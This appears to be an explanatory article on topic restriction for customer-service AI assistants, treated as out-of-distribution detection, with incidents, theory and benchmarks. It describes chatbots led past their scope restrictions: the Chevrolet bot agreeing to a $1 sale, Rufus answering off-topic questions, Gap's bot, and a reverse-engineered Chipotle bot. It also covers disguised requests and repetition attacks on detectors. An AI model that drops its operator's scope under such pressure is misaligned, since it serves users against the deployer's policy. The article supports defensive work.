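# Restricting AI assistants to permitted topics as an out-of-distribution detection problem

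## What topic restriction is and why deployers want it

Topic restriction is the practice of limiting an AI assistant to the subjects its operator deployed it for. Many customer-service assistants now run on large language models, which will attempt almost any request. A shop or a bank that deploys one usually wants it only to answer questions about its own products and services and politely refuse the rest. The assistant's scope is the set of requests the operator's policy permits, and any request outside it is off-topic. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026) call this task "scoping" in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*. They require a scoped system to recognise relevant requests, reject the others, and keep up the quality of its answers to the relevant ones. The last condition rules out an assistant that avoids going off-topic by declining everything.

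### A bank's help assistant

Take a bank whose help assistant may discuss accounts, cards and payments. Four requests show the range of what it will meet.

| Request | Kind | What the policy calls for |
|---|---|---|
| "I've lost my debit card. How do I freeze it?" | Permitted | Answer |
| "Write a Python function that reverses a linked list." | Plainly off-topic | Decline |
| "Should I move my savings into an index fund?" | Adjacent topic | Decline |
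| "My card payments are in a linked list and I need the latest first. Write the Python function that reverses it." | Disguised request | Decline |

An adjacent topic is outside the permitted scope but shares vocabulary or purpose with a permitted topic. Investing is adjacent to accounts and payments because customers hold their savings in accounts and move them by making payments, but this bank has not cleared its assistant to answer questions about whether to invest those savings. The disguised request is for the same code as the plain coding request, but its wording includes many things that bank customers talk about.

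Real banks draw a similar line. Commonwealth Bank of Australia has been testing an assistant called Companion with selected customers. According to CommBank's *Reimagining banking*, it works best with topics such as transactions, managing money, business cashflow and the bank's own products. It does not provide financial advice or credit assistance on regulated products, or make decisions on a customer's behalf (CommBank, 2026). Many ordinary questions could fall under either "managing money", which is in scope, or "financial advice", which is not.

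### Allowlists and blocklists

A deployer can write such a policy as a blocklist, which forbids the listed subjects or words and allows everything else, or as an allowlist, which permits the listed subjects and forbids everything else. The bank's allowlist is three words long, but its blocklist would have to include programming, recipes, homework, poetry, politics, and any other unrelated subject users might raise. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) point out that nobody can complete such a list by hand, and that filters based on blacklists or hand-picked examples also block many legitimate requests.

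In January 2025, for example, a customer asked the British bank Virgin Money's chatbot about merging two Virgin Money savings accounts, and the bot replied: "Please don't use words like that." Hogg (2025), in *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’*, reported that the likely trigger was the bank's own name. Virgin Money said that more than a single word was involved, so this may not have been purely a blocklist failure. From the outside, though, it looks as if the bot matched a word without considering what the customer wanted.

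An allowlist saves the deployer from listing every forbidden topic, but some component, here called the gate, must then judge anything a person can type, including requests that nobody imagined when building it. Tests of the gate can only sample these requests. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for purpose-specific assistants, describes the space of off-topic requests as too vast to cover and draws its test questions from a range of academic subjects instead. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of problem open-set recognition, in which a system has seen examples of some classes and must reject inputs from classes it has never seen. A closely related problem is out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs that do not come from the same source as a set of reference examples. This framing seems to fit the bank, which can collect thousands of permitted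 requests but only a tiny fraction of the rest.

Deployers can also mix the two kinds of list. Commonwealth Bank expects customers to tell Companion things they would not tell a branch employee, and iTnews' *CBA's AI Companion is expected to face some hard questions* describes guardrails that detect questions touching on problem gambling or financial abuse, a short list of named subjects added to the general scope.

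Topic restriction differs from filtering dangerous content because most off-topic requests are harmless. As Yunis and colleagues note, scoping accepts a small set of requests and refuses a large one, the reverse of a safety filter. Whether a request is off-topic also depends on the deployment. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whichever company's assistant gives them, but a request to reverse a linked list is off-topic for a bank's assistant and acceptable for a programming school's. A model's safety training therefore doesn't help much with topic restriction, because nothing in the linked-list request is objectionable in itself. A topic gate can't replace a safety filter either, because harmful requests can be on-topic, as when someone asks a bank's assistant how to get into a relative's account unnoticed.

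### How a gate decides

A gate has to turn a text into a number, called a score. One common method uses an embedding, a vector (a long list of numbers) computed from a text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The bank could embed a few hundred permitted requests, then embed each new request as it arrives and use its distance from its nearest neighbours among them as the score. Other gates take their score from a trained classifier or from the language model itself. All of these gates then apply a threshold, the score at which they switch from accepting to declining.

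Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a message is less like the bank's examples. In this invented case, the lost card scores 0.10, the disguised request 0.35, the index fund 0.40 and the plain coding request 0.90. A threshold of 0.60 stops the plain coding request but lets the index fund and the disguised request through. The bank could stop all three by lowering the threshold to 0.30. But a customer who writes "toddler posted my plastic down a drain, what now" might score 0.45, because none of the bank's examples sounded like that, and would then be turned away too.

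Answering an off-topic request is a false acceptance, and declining a permitted one is a false refusal. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, the bank needs a score that better separates permitted requests from off-topic ones. Setting the threshold is as much a business decision as a technical one. Chua and colleagues suggest basing it on how much risk the application can tolerate. They also allow for escalating a request instead of refusing it, which for a bank might mean passing doubtful cases to a member of staff.

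### Where a gate can sit

The gate can stand before the model, inside it, or on its output.

A gate can be placed in front of the model to read each request first. If the gate declines the request, the model never runs. This can save computation when the gate is much smaller than the model. The gate can also be another full language model. Gary Longsine, a security executive, told CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) that using a second model to review incoming queries could work reasonably well, though it would require extra computation and perhaps add some delay. The weakness of a gate in this position is that it can judge only the request, which is where a disguised attempt looks least suspicious.

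The simplest way to restrict topics inside the model is the system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions, which users normally do not see. The bank writes that the assistant handles accounts, cards and payments and declines everything else, and the model applies the rule while composing its answer. Nik Kale, a member of the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, described such a prompt to CIO as "a suggestion, not an enforcement mechanism". Deployers with access to the model's weights can also train it to refuse off-topic requests, or fit a probe, a small classifier that runs on the model's internal activations as it processes the request. Yunis and colleagues tested all three methods.

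An output gate checks the draft answer before the customer sees it. This is useful for disguised requests, because the answer can be off-topic even when the question sounds permitted. The fourth request in the table mentions card payments, but its answer is a block of Python. However, the bank has to pay for the answer even if the gate blocks it. If the assistant shows its text as it generates it, the customer may also see part of a reply before the gate blocks it.

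These positions are compatible. Ian Jacobs, an analyst quoted in CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026), advises companies to enforce scope "at the product level, not just in the prompt".

### Incidents

The best-known failure dates from December 2023. Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealership, and noticed that its chat window ran on ChatGPT. White asked it for a Python script, the least dealership-like request that came to mind, and got one. Screenshots spread, and others joined in. One user got the bot to agree to sell a car for $1. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) noted that the agreement was not legally binding. The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer’s AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* reported that another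 user got the bot to recommend a Ford.

Fullpath, the vendor, took the bot off that dealer's site. Its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, said that failed attempts far outnumbered successful ones and that some users had kept trying for hours. Business Insider reviewed some of the logs and confirmed that the bot had often refused. Viral screenshots are a poor guide to how often a gate fails, because people rarely post the refusals. About a day after the story broke, The Autopian found Fullpath's bots refusing every non-automotive question, even those loosely connected to cars. So the vendor could tighten the scope quickly, but that test could not show whether ordinary shoppers then met more false refusals.

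More than two years later the same thing was happening at a much larger company. In March 2026 a user on X showed Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, answering a modelling question from robotics. Reporters for Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* (2026) then got it to explain the architectural differences between x86 and ARM processors on the first try. Most of their other attempts failed. Asked whether the AI bubble would burst, Rufus began to answer and stopped abruptly, which is how a gate on the output would look to a user, though the cause is unknown. CIO also managed to reproduce off-topic behaviour in April, at a time when users were passing around examples of the bot writing Fibonacci code and giving a full recipe for spaghetti bolognese. (Amazon renamed Rufus Alexa for Shopping on May 13, according to Amazon.)

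Answering the processor question was reported as a failure, but it may not have been one. One Tom's Hardware reader reasonably objected that comparing two types of product is what a shopping assistant is for. Without the deployer's written policy, an outsider often cannot tell whether an answer on an adjacent topic is correct or a false acceptance.

In December 2025, the clothing retailer Gap's chatbot answered questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany, The Information reported, and Sierra, which supplied the software, apologised. Sierra blamed a "bad actor" who, according to EMARKETER's *Gap’s AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*, had tried to break the assistants of more than a dozen of its clients. The search company Glean's chatbot went off topic without any such attempt. A reporter for The Information asked it how much vodka to buy for a party, then for medical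 and legal advice in case a guest got hurt, and it replied to every request.

### Cost, liability, reputation and security

Deployers give several reasons for wanting a gate, and the reasons do not all call for the same one.

Cost is the motive that people have tried to quantify. Providers often charge for language models by the token, a fragment of text of roughly a word or less. Kale estimates that "Where's my order?" takes 200 to 300 tokens and a linked-list request more than 2,000. If 5% of sessions each use ten times as many tokens as an ordinary session, they account for about a third of the total (0.5 out of 1.45). The 5% is an assumption, however, and others quoted by CIO doubt that off-topic use matters. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group asks why anyone would bother when free chatbots exist. Nader Henein of Gartner observes that most large organisations either pay a flat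 rate or run their own models. If the aim is to control cost, a gate can let through an occasional recipe request as long as it stops heavy and repeated off-topic use.

Legal liability comes from different requests. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2023) told banks that their chatbots must comply with the same consumer financial laws as the processes they replace. A linked list poses little legal risk to a bank, but an unlicensed opinion on index funds poses a good deal, so the bank's exposure lies mostly in topics adjacent to the permitted ones, where a topic gate's decision is hardest. Much of the exposure also lies within the permitted topics. Air Canada lost in small claims court after a customer asked about fares and its chatbot promised a discount that was no longer available. The $1 car offer also came up in a conversation about buying a car, so even a perfectly accurate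 topic gate would have allowed both conversations.

The damage to a company's reputation depends on what the assistant talks about. CX Foundation considers a stray coding answer a minor embarrassment at most, and reserves "serious trust crisis" for cases involving pricing, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. Gap's experience suggests that a few more subjects belong on that list. *AI's Next Smart Move Might Be Scrapping the Chatbot* (Olson, 2025) describes companies that are dropping the chat window because of liability and loss of control.

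The security argument for restricting topics is that an off-topic answer is a symptom of a wider weakness. St-Maurice suggests that an attacker who gets a shop's chatbot to write code will wonder what else it might do. Lei and colleagues similarly argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, which signals weakness against worse attacks. It seems plausible that an off-topic answer is a warning sign, but it is weak proof of such a weakness. The Watsonville bot wrote Python for strangers but, according to Horwitz, never disclosed confidential dealership data. What an attacker can reach depends on which records and tools the company has connected to the assistant, and restricting topics does not change those connections.

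A dispute over Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering bot, shows that a chatbot can have a security problem unrelated to the topic of any single request. In April 2026 Chipotle told CIO that a viral image of Pepper writing code was Photoshopped, and that Pepper neither used generative AI nor could code. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* later reported that one developer had reverse-engineered the protocol behind Pepper, that another had connected the bot to a programming tool, and that Chipotle had then changed its product to prevent this. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If Gizmodo's account is right, a topic gate would have made the connection useless for programming, but it would not have stopped outside software from sending requests to the bot without going through Chipotle's website.

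## How far an allowlist fits the theory of open-set recognition

Yunis and colleagues write scoping as a function f on the set of all possible queries. One part of that set, D, holds the relevant queries. R is the set of possible replies, and the symbol ⊥, which lies outside R, stands for a rejection. A correct function satisfies:

f(q) ∈ R if q is in D, and f(q) = ⊥ if it is not.

Chua and colleagues separate deciding whether a prompt is off-topic from generating the reply. Their gate is a function F(S, U) of the system prompt S, which sets the scope, and the user's prompt U. It returns 1 if U is off-topic relative to S and 0 otherwise, and it can also return a score between 0 and 1. Unlike f, which has one deployer's policy built in, F takes the policy as an input, so one gate can serve both a bank and a programming school. They note that if S is as open as "Chat about anything", the idea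 of an off-topic request loses most of its meaning.

Neither definition mentions probability. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) adds it by assuming that in-scope requests follow a "target distribution induced by S". Under this assumption, a gate is an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. But a scope does not induce a distribution by itself. The bank's policy permits questions about cards, but its customers determine how often those questions come up and how they are worded.

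### Open space risk

Open-set recognition comes from computer vision. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal account of it. The paper describes a classifier that learns to tell dogs from frogs and birds. A support vector machine, a standard method, does this by placing a flat boundary between the dogs and the other animals. It then labels everything on the dogs' side as a dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training set, so a raccoon that falls on that side is labelled a dog too.

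A bank would have the same problem if it decided which messages to allow with a classifier that sorts them into accounts, cards and payments. The three classes cover the whole input space, so the linked-list request gets one of the three labels, all of which are wrong. Adding a fourth class with examples of recipes and homework moves the boundaries, but the classes still cover the whole space, and a question about beekeeping may well be labelled as payments. Refusing whenever the classifier is uncertain doesn't solve this either. *Learning and the Unknown*, by Boult and colleagues, states that "uncertain is not unknown", and a classifier can be confident about an input from an unknown class.

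Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all known examples open space, and they penalise a classifier for claiming it. Let f(x) now be 1 if the classifier accepts the point x and 0 if it does not, let O be the open space, and let B be a ball large enough to contain both O and the positive examples. The open space risk is:

R(f) = (∫ f(x) dx over O) / (∫ f(x) dx over B)

Open space risk is the share of the accepted volume that lies in open space. Suppose the bank's permitted examples fill a disc of radius 1 at the centre of a flat map of radius 10. A straight boundary just outside the disc accepts a little over half of the map, and about 98% of what it accepts is open space. A circle of radius 1.5 around the examples lowers the risk to 56%, and a circle of radius 1 lowers it to zero.

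Minimising open space risk alone favours a gate that accepts very little, so Scheirer and colleagues minimise the sum of this risk and a weighted measure of error on the training data. But a gate that accepted only a tiny ball around each of the bank's examples could still score zero on both terms while rejecting the customer whose toddler put a bank card down a drain. The formula doesn't specify how far from the examples open space begins, which is most of what the bank needs to decide.

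In other respects the theory suits a bank that has many examples of permitted requests and few of other requests. The literature on OOD detection is also relevant, because *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) treats the two fields as branches of one problem.

### Where the analogy strains

In the vision examples, an unknown class is one that the classifier was not trained on. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, similarly assumes that OOD inputs fall outside the model's knowledge, and so treats accurate uncertainty estimates as a requirement for detecting them. This works poorly for a language model at a bank. Its training text probably included many solutions to the linked-list problem and perhaps no account of how this bank's customers freeze a card. The model could easily be more confident about the off-topic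 request than about the permitted one. Shaheen and Mendelson also observe that training on web-scale text has blurred the boundary between in and out of distribution. For a topic gate, "out of distribution" can only mean outside the deployer's policy.

That policy is a rule, and the bank's examples are only a sample of the requests it covers. The examples may also include requests the policy forbids. If the bank takes them from last year's chat logs, and customers asked about index funds all year, a detector will score the next such question as ordinary. A permitted question that nobody asked, such as how to close a late parent's account from abroad, will score as unusual.

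The same gap appears when two deployers have similar customers. Two banks could have nearly identical chat logs when only one of them has clearance to discuss investments. If both build detectors from their logs, they will get nearly identical detectors, although they need different ones. F(S, U) avoids this problem because S differs between the banks.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) distinguish two kinds of shift in *ImageNet-OOD*: semantic shift, which changes the label, and covariate shift, which changes the data but preserves the label. For an allowlist, the label is whether the policy permits the request. The index-fund question is a semantic shift even though it uses banking vocabulary. The toddler message is a covariate shift because it reports a lost card in an unusual way. The bank wants its gate to flag only the first, but both can look unusual next to the reference examples.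 Yang and colleagues call OOD detection "notoriously ill-defined", and researchers disagree about which kind of shift a detector should catch.

Another difficulty is that one message can contain both permitted and unpermitted requests, whereas Scheirer and colleagues assume that a sample is either positive or negative. A bank customer may write: "I've lost my card, please freeze it, and could you do a birthday poem for my husband?" The assistant should freeze the card without writing the poem, so it can't simply accept or decline the whole message. It has to split the message before classifying it, or check the draft reply. Some messages also have no clear topic without the ones before them, such as "And the other one?" F(S, U) takes a single user prompt, and Chua and colleagues list multi-turn dialogues among the complications still to be handled.

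### What overlap makes impossible

Even if the bank accepts the statistical framing, there is a limit to what it can learn from permitted examples alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study this limit in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on in-distribution examples, is guaranteed to approach the best available detector as the number of examples grows. The guarantee must hold for every case under consideration, including every possible share of OOD inputs in the traffic, because the training examples give no information about that share.

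If a share π of requests is off-topic, a gate's overall error is (1 − π) times its false refusal rate plus π times its false acceptance rate. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable only if, for every π, the lowest achievable overall error equals the same sum with each rate minimised separately. That sum is always zero, because a gate can avoid all false refusals by accepting everything, or all false acceptances by declining everything. Detection is therefore learnable only if a single gate can avoid both kinds of error, which is impossible if permitted and off-topic requests overlap.

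To see how this affects adjacent topics, suppose the bank's gate can sort requests into three regions but can't distinguish requests within a region.

| Region | Share of permitted requests | Share of off-topic requests |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday banking | 80% | 0% |
| What to do with savings | 20% | 30% |
| Everything else | 0% | 70% |

The bank should accept the first region and decline the last. If it accepts the savings region, it answers 30% of off-topic requests, and if it declines that region, it refuses 20% of permitted ones. No threshold can improve on the better of these two choices, and which one is better depends on how much of the traffic is off-topic. When 10% of all requests are off-topic, accepting the region gets 3% of requests wrong and declining it gets 18% wrong. When 60% are off-topic, accepting gets 18% wrong and declining gets 8% wrong. The error rates are equal when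 40% are off-topic, at 12% each.

So overlap sets a minimum error. The bank also can't tell which choice achieves that minimum, because its permitted examples fill in only the middle column of the table. Those examples are compatible with any figures in the last column and any value of π, so collecting more of them would not help. Fang and colleagues prove that any overlap makes detection unlearnable for detectors that have a single permitted class and are built from a standard neural network or from a threshold on one of the common scores.

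Fang and colleagues also prove that out-of-distribution detection is not learnable for many model families even when the two kinds of input never overlap, essentially because finitely many examples leave too much of the input space undecided. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) adds that some cases are learnable only in a weaker, "non-uniform" sense, where the number of examples needed can depend on the distributions involved. A deployer then could not know in advance how many examples were enough.

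The theory is more encouraging about plainly off-topic requests. If a fixed gap separates them from the permitted ones, detection is learnable under suitable conditions, and even a simple nearest-neighbour detector will eventually succeed. Detection may not be learnable for requests that resemble the permitted ones (near-OOD), and Fang and colleagues leave a full theory of these cases open.

Whether adjacent topics overlap depends on what information the gate has. As strings of text they may hardly overlap, because a clear policy assigns each message one verdict. But an embedding discards some of the information in the text, so two messages with different verdicts can end up almost at the same point. Other messages are ambiguous even when the gate has the full text. "What's the best thing to do with my savings?" could come from a customer comparing the bank's own accounts or from one thinking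 about shares. No detector could tell which from that sentence alone, but the assistant could ask.

There is also a positive theorem for finite sets of inputs, such as all messages up to a given length. It has little practical use because, with no other information, a gate with this guarantee would have to decline every message missing from its training data, and that data would have to include nearly every permitted message.

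These theorems all concern gates that learn only from permitted examples. The bank can also get information about the last column of the table from a written policy that excludes investment advice, or from examples of off-topic requests. The theorems are therefore a strong argument against relying only on permitted requests, but a much weaker argument against topic gates in general.

### The "wrong question" objection

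Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Most of the detectors they examine don't measure the probability that an input came from a different source, which is what a user of the detector wants to know. These detectors start from a classifier trained on the known classes. Some measure how far an input's features, the classifier's internal description of it, lie from those of the training data. Others measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to assign.

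In one experiment, an image classifier was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested on dogs. It had not needed to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so it placed the dogs among the cats. A standard distance score separated known from unknown images with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random out-of-distribution input as more anomalous than a random in-distribution one. A bank's classifier for questions about accounts, cards and payments has a similar problem when a customer asks about investments.

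Larger models reduce the problem but don't remove it. Li and colleagues tested how well the features could separate known from unknown images by training an "oracle" classifier on the features of both, although a real detector would not have the unknown images for training. On a difficult set of unknown images, the oracle's AUROC still fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect, even with features from a very large model pre-trained on internet-scale data. Practical detectors did worse. Keeping only the most useful features raised a distance detector's AUROC by over 10 points on average, but the best features for one set of unknown images made detection worse on others.

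They also found failures in language. They took a model trained on the MultiNLI dataset to judge how one sentence relates to another, and set thresholds that accepted 95% of MultiNLI inputs. Detectors based on the model's uncertainty also accepted over 95% of inputs from a second dataset, SNLI, and over 92% from a third, QNLI. The SNLI result is weaker evidence of failure, because SNLI poses the same task as MultiNLI with the same three labels, so an allowlist would be correct to accept it.

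The objection also applies to modelling the permitted inputs directly, without a classifier. Such a model estimates p(x), how common x is among permitted inputs, whereas the probability that x is off-topic depends on the ratio p(x | off-topic) / p(x). Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with normally distributed permitted and OOD inputs, with means of 0 and 2 respectively and a standard deviation of 1. The points −3 and 3 are equally rare among permitted inputs, so a gate based on p(x) has to treat them alike. But the OOD density is about 55 times the permitted density at 3, and about one three-thousandth of it at −3. Like the point at −3, the toddler message is unusual without being any more like an off-topic request.

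Later work on images mostly supports Li and colleagues. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), the best detector built on a supervised model still accepted 64.4% of the unknown images at a threshold that accepted 95% of the known ones. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) agrees about the underlying limit but traces one failure to a benchmark that had put a class from the training data into the "unknown" set. Correcting this error raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. A bank could spoil its own test in a similar way by leaving investment questions among its permitted examples.

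### Choosing a stand-in for everything else

One response is to defend modelling only what is acceptable, as *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) does for safety filtering. The paper counts off-topic queries among the things such a filter should flag. When set to catch 95% of the offensive tweets in the OffensEval benchmark, its detector flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best rival. This is impressive but weak evidence about topic restriction. The detector's reference prompts came from general collections of instructions, in which a linked-list request would be quite typical. Tweets also differ from instructions in style as well as content, and a detector couldn't rely on that difference in style to flag a bank customer's index-fund question.

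A better reply is to accept the objection and choose a stand-in for the off-topic density, which the bank does not know. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, implies that among all gates with a given false refusal rate, the one that catches the most off-topic requests refuses a request when the ratio of off-topic to permitted density exceeds a threshold. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, call the stand-in a proxy and show that several existing detectors already amount to a ratio test against one.

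Even a detector built only from permitted examples implicitly uses a proxy for OOD inputs. According to *FLatS* (2023), most distance-based detectors in effect assume that OOD inputs are spread uniformly over the whole space. This is a poor assumption for a bank, whose customers surely ask about investments more often than volcanoes.

The bank can train an ordinary classifier on examples of permitted and off-topic requests instead of estimating either density separately. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that the optimal binary classifier trained on in-distribution and OOD examples solves the detection problem for the kind of OOD data it was trained on. The bank's classifier therefore estimates the right quantity, provided its off-topic examples resemble the off-topic requests the assistant receives in use.

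Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an "other" class. It recognised bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups, but struggled with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. They accept that an "anything else" class is the most natural fix for a supervised detector, but consider representative examples unrealistic in many settings, such as autonomous driving.

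A bank can probably collect examples of what it excludes more easily than a carmaker can, because it can name its nearest exclusions, such as investing, tax and insurance, and write or generate examples of each. Chua and colleagues, for example, used a language model to generate over two million pairs of system and user prompts. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) describes a proxy as incorporating people's subjective understanding of what is out of distribution. People decide the boundary of an allowlist, so this subjectivity is less of a problem there than it might seem in image recognition.

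A proxy can help the bank in the earlier example choose between the two errors, but it does not remove the overlap between adjacent topics. If the bank learned from its proxy that 30% of off-topic requests concern savings, and from a review of its traffic that 10% of all requests are off-topic, it would know to accept the savings region. It would still get 3% of all requests wrong until it had a gate that could tell off-topic requests about savings from permitted ones.

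## Test sets, metrics and what a good score means in service

The shares in that example were made up. Measuring a real gate's errors requires collecting requests and labeling the off-topic ones. Researchers mostly reuse a few public datasets designed for an older kind of chatbot, which checks each request against a fixed list of intents. An intent is the task a user wants done, such as freezing a card, and a request that matches nothing on the list counts as out of scope.

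### The datasets

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, the best known of these. Paid crowd workers wrote queries to an imaginary assistant whose 150 intents range from banking and travel to cooking and small talk. They wrote some of the out-of-scope queries by mistake, while trying to write for one of the intents. They wrote others in response to prompts on topics found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere. Only about 69% of the queries written for these prompts were out of scope, so people who knew all the intents had to check them.

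Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) built a larger off-topic set, ROSTD, in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*. They started with an existing collection of requests about matters such as alarms and the weather, showed annotators examples of every intent in it, and asked them to write sensible English sentences that fitted none of those intents. Two other annotators checked each sentence, and a third settled disagreements.

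SNIPS and Banking77 contain no off-topic requests, so researchers create some by withholding whole intents from training and treating them as off-topic in the test. Shaheen and Mendelson permitted five SNIPS intents, including playing music and rating books, and held out weather forecasts and restaurant bookings. Banking77 (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020, *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*) consists of customer-service queries to a bank, sorted so finely that losing a card and finding it again are different intents. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021, *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*) held out 27 of the 77 Banking77 intents at random.

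Researchers also pair two whole datasets. They often treat 20 Newsgroups (posts to online discussion groups) as permitted and SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) as off-topic.

| Dataset | Permitted side | Off-topic side | Sample off-topic item |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 22,500 queries, 150 intents | 1,200 queries | "create a contact labeled mom" |
| ROSTD | About 43,000 queries, 12 intents | 4,590 sentences | "fix a pot of coffee" |
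| SNIPS (about 15,000 queries) | 5 intents | 2 intents | A request for a weather forecast |
| Banking77 (13,083 queries) | 50 intents | 27 intents | "Could you assist me in finding my lost card?" |
| 20 Newsgroups and SST-2 | Discussion posts | Film-review sentences | A sentence from a film review |

The Banking77 sample shows that the main thing these datasets lack is a scope policy. They use a list of intents instead, and when researchers hold out some intents, the remaining list can be one that no deployer would write. In the 27-intent split, a gate is penalized for accepting a question about a lost card. In a similar split that Zhang and colleagues made of CLINC150's banking queries, the gate should accept questions about a blocked account but decline requests to freeze one. CLINC150 as a whole permits too much for a bank's assistant, which would have to decline most of the permitted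 queries, such as requests for jokes about politicians and questions about whether old rice is safe to eat.

The datasets also consist of single short messages, averaging 7 to 12 words, so they don't test messages that depend on earlier turns, such as "And the other one?" *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar, 2025) covers conversations among several people. On dialogue from television shows, three open language models had F1 scores between 12 and 39 out of 100 for out-of-scope utterances. F1 combines the share of out-of-scope messages caught with the share of rejections that are correct. Those models are now dated, but people scored only 63 on the same task, perhaps because the intents overlap.

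The datasets also don't include users who try to get past the gate. Annotators wrote the off-topic items at researchers' request and had no reason to disguise them. Some newer test sets fill part of these gaps. For example, OffTopicEval includes disguised requests, and CantTalkAboutThis includes conversations that drift off topic.

The term "out of scope" can also cause confusion. *ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a question that is on the subject of a retrieved document but that the document doesn't answer. A high score on that task doesn't measure whether a bank's assistant will refuse to write Python.

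### Near and far tests

In a near-OOD test, the off-topic inputs resemble the permitted ones in style and differ only in subject, as when a researcher splits one dataset by intent. In a far-OOD test, the off-topic inputs come from an unrelated dataset and differ in both style and subject, so a detector can score well by using length, punctuation or general vocabulary without measuring the subject.

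*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) shows how much a detector's score depends on the test set. The detector used a pre-trained language model, RoBERTa, to measure how far each text's embedding lay from those of the permitted texts. It separated newsgroup posts from film-review sentences with an AUROC of 1.000, and reviews in the IMDB dataset from those in SST-2 with an AUROC of 0.996. Subject can't explain the second result, because both datasets are about films. When Uppaal and colleagues split a single news collection into known and unknown topics, the AUROC fell to 0.550, barely above chance. A bank that has to tell questions about savings accounts from questions about index funds faces a task much closer to the news test.

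Far-OOD scores can also lead to choosing the wrong detector. When Uppaal and colleagues instead measured the distance to the nearest permitted examples, they got 0.816 on the news topics with the pre-trained model and 0.925 after training it to classify the known topics. The same training had made detection worse on the newsgroup pairs. In Shaheen and Mendelson's 2026 experiments, a detector based on likelihood ratios scored 0.999 on newsgroups against film reviews, while their own method scored 0.978. They also tested both on AGNews, a set of news articles on four topics, with each topic taking a turn as the permitted one. There the likelihood-ratio detector scored 0.73 to 0.82 and their method scored 0.88 to 0.98. The order did not reverse on every near-OOD set, so these results do not give a general rule for choosing detectors.

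The labels in near-OOD tests can be wrong for the purpose. When Shaheen and Mendelson permitted only business news, the technology articles their detector accepted most confidently were mainly about earnings and markets, such as a report of the computer maker Gateway's quarterly loss. That article is labelled technology in the dataset, so accepting it counts as an error, though an editor might well have called it business.

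Arora, Huang and He (2021) offer an explanation for the gap between near and far scores in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. They distinguish semantic shift from background shift, a change of style or setting that is close to covariate shift. They then compared two detectors on 14 pairs of datasets. One flags texts on which a classifier has low confidence, and the other flags texts to which a language model assigns a low probability. Four of the pairs show the pattern:

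| Permitted texts | Texts to detect | What mainly changes | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | Other news topics | Subject | 0.789 | 0.602 |
| Four types of Wikipedia entry | Other types | Subject | 0.888 | 0.754 |
| SST-2 film reviews | IMDB film reviews | Style | 0.662 | 0.979 |
| SST-2 film reviews | Yelp business reviews | Setting | 0.575 | 0.987 |

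Twelve of the 14 pairs involve background shift, and the probability detector won on 11 of those, so an average over all the pairs would favour it even though it is worse at detecting a new subject. Its success on background shift may not even be desirable, because a detector that flags the Yelp reviews blocks inputs that the model handles well. The classifier, trained to tell positive from negative film reviews, labelled 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 93.8% of film reviews.

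Both detectors did poorly on sentences that researchers had altered to expose weaknesses in language models. In one such set, each item contains the phrase "and true is true" five times. The probability detector's AUROC there was 0.196, so it usually scored the padded texts as more normal than the ordinary ones. Arora and colleagues warn that people could use repetition to attack such a detector.

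### Off-topic requests from the same domain

Zhang and colleagues asked whether CLINC150's out-of-scope queries could test an assistant with a narrow scope, such as a bank's. Of 100 queries they sampled, 4 related to banking and none to credit cards. The out-of-scope queries resemble permitted ones in style, but most are about subjects far from banking, so they mainly test whether a bank's assistant can reject distant topics.

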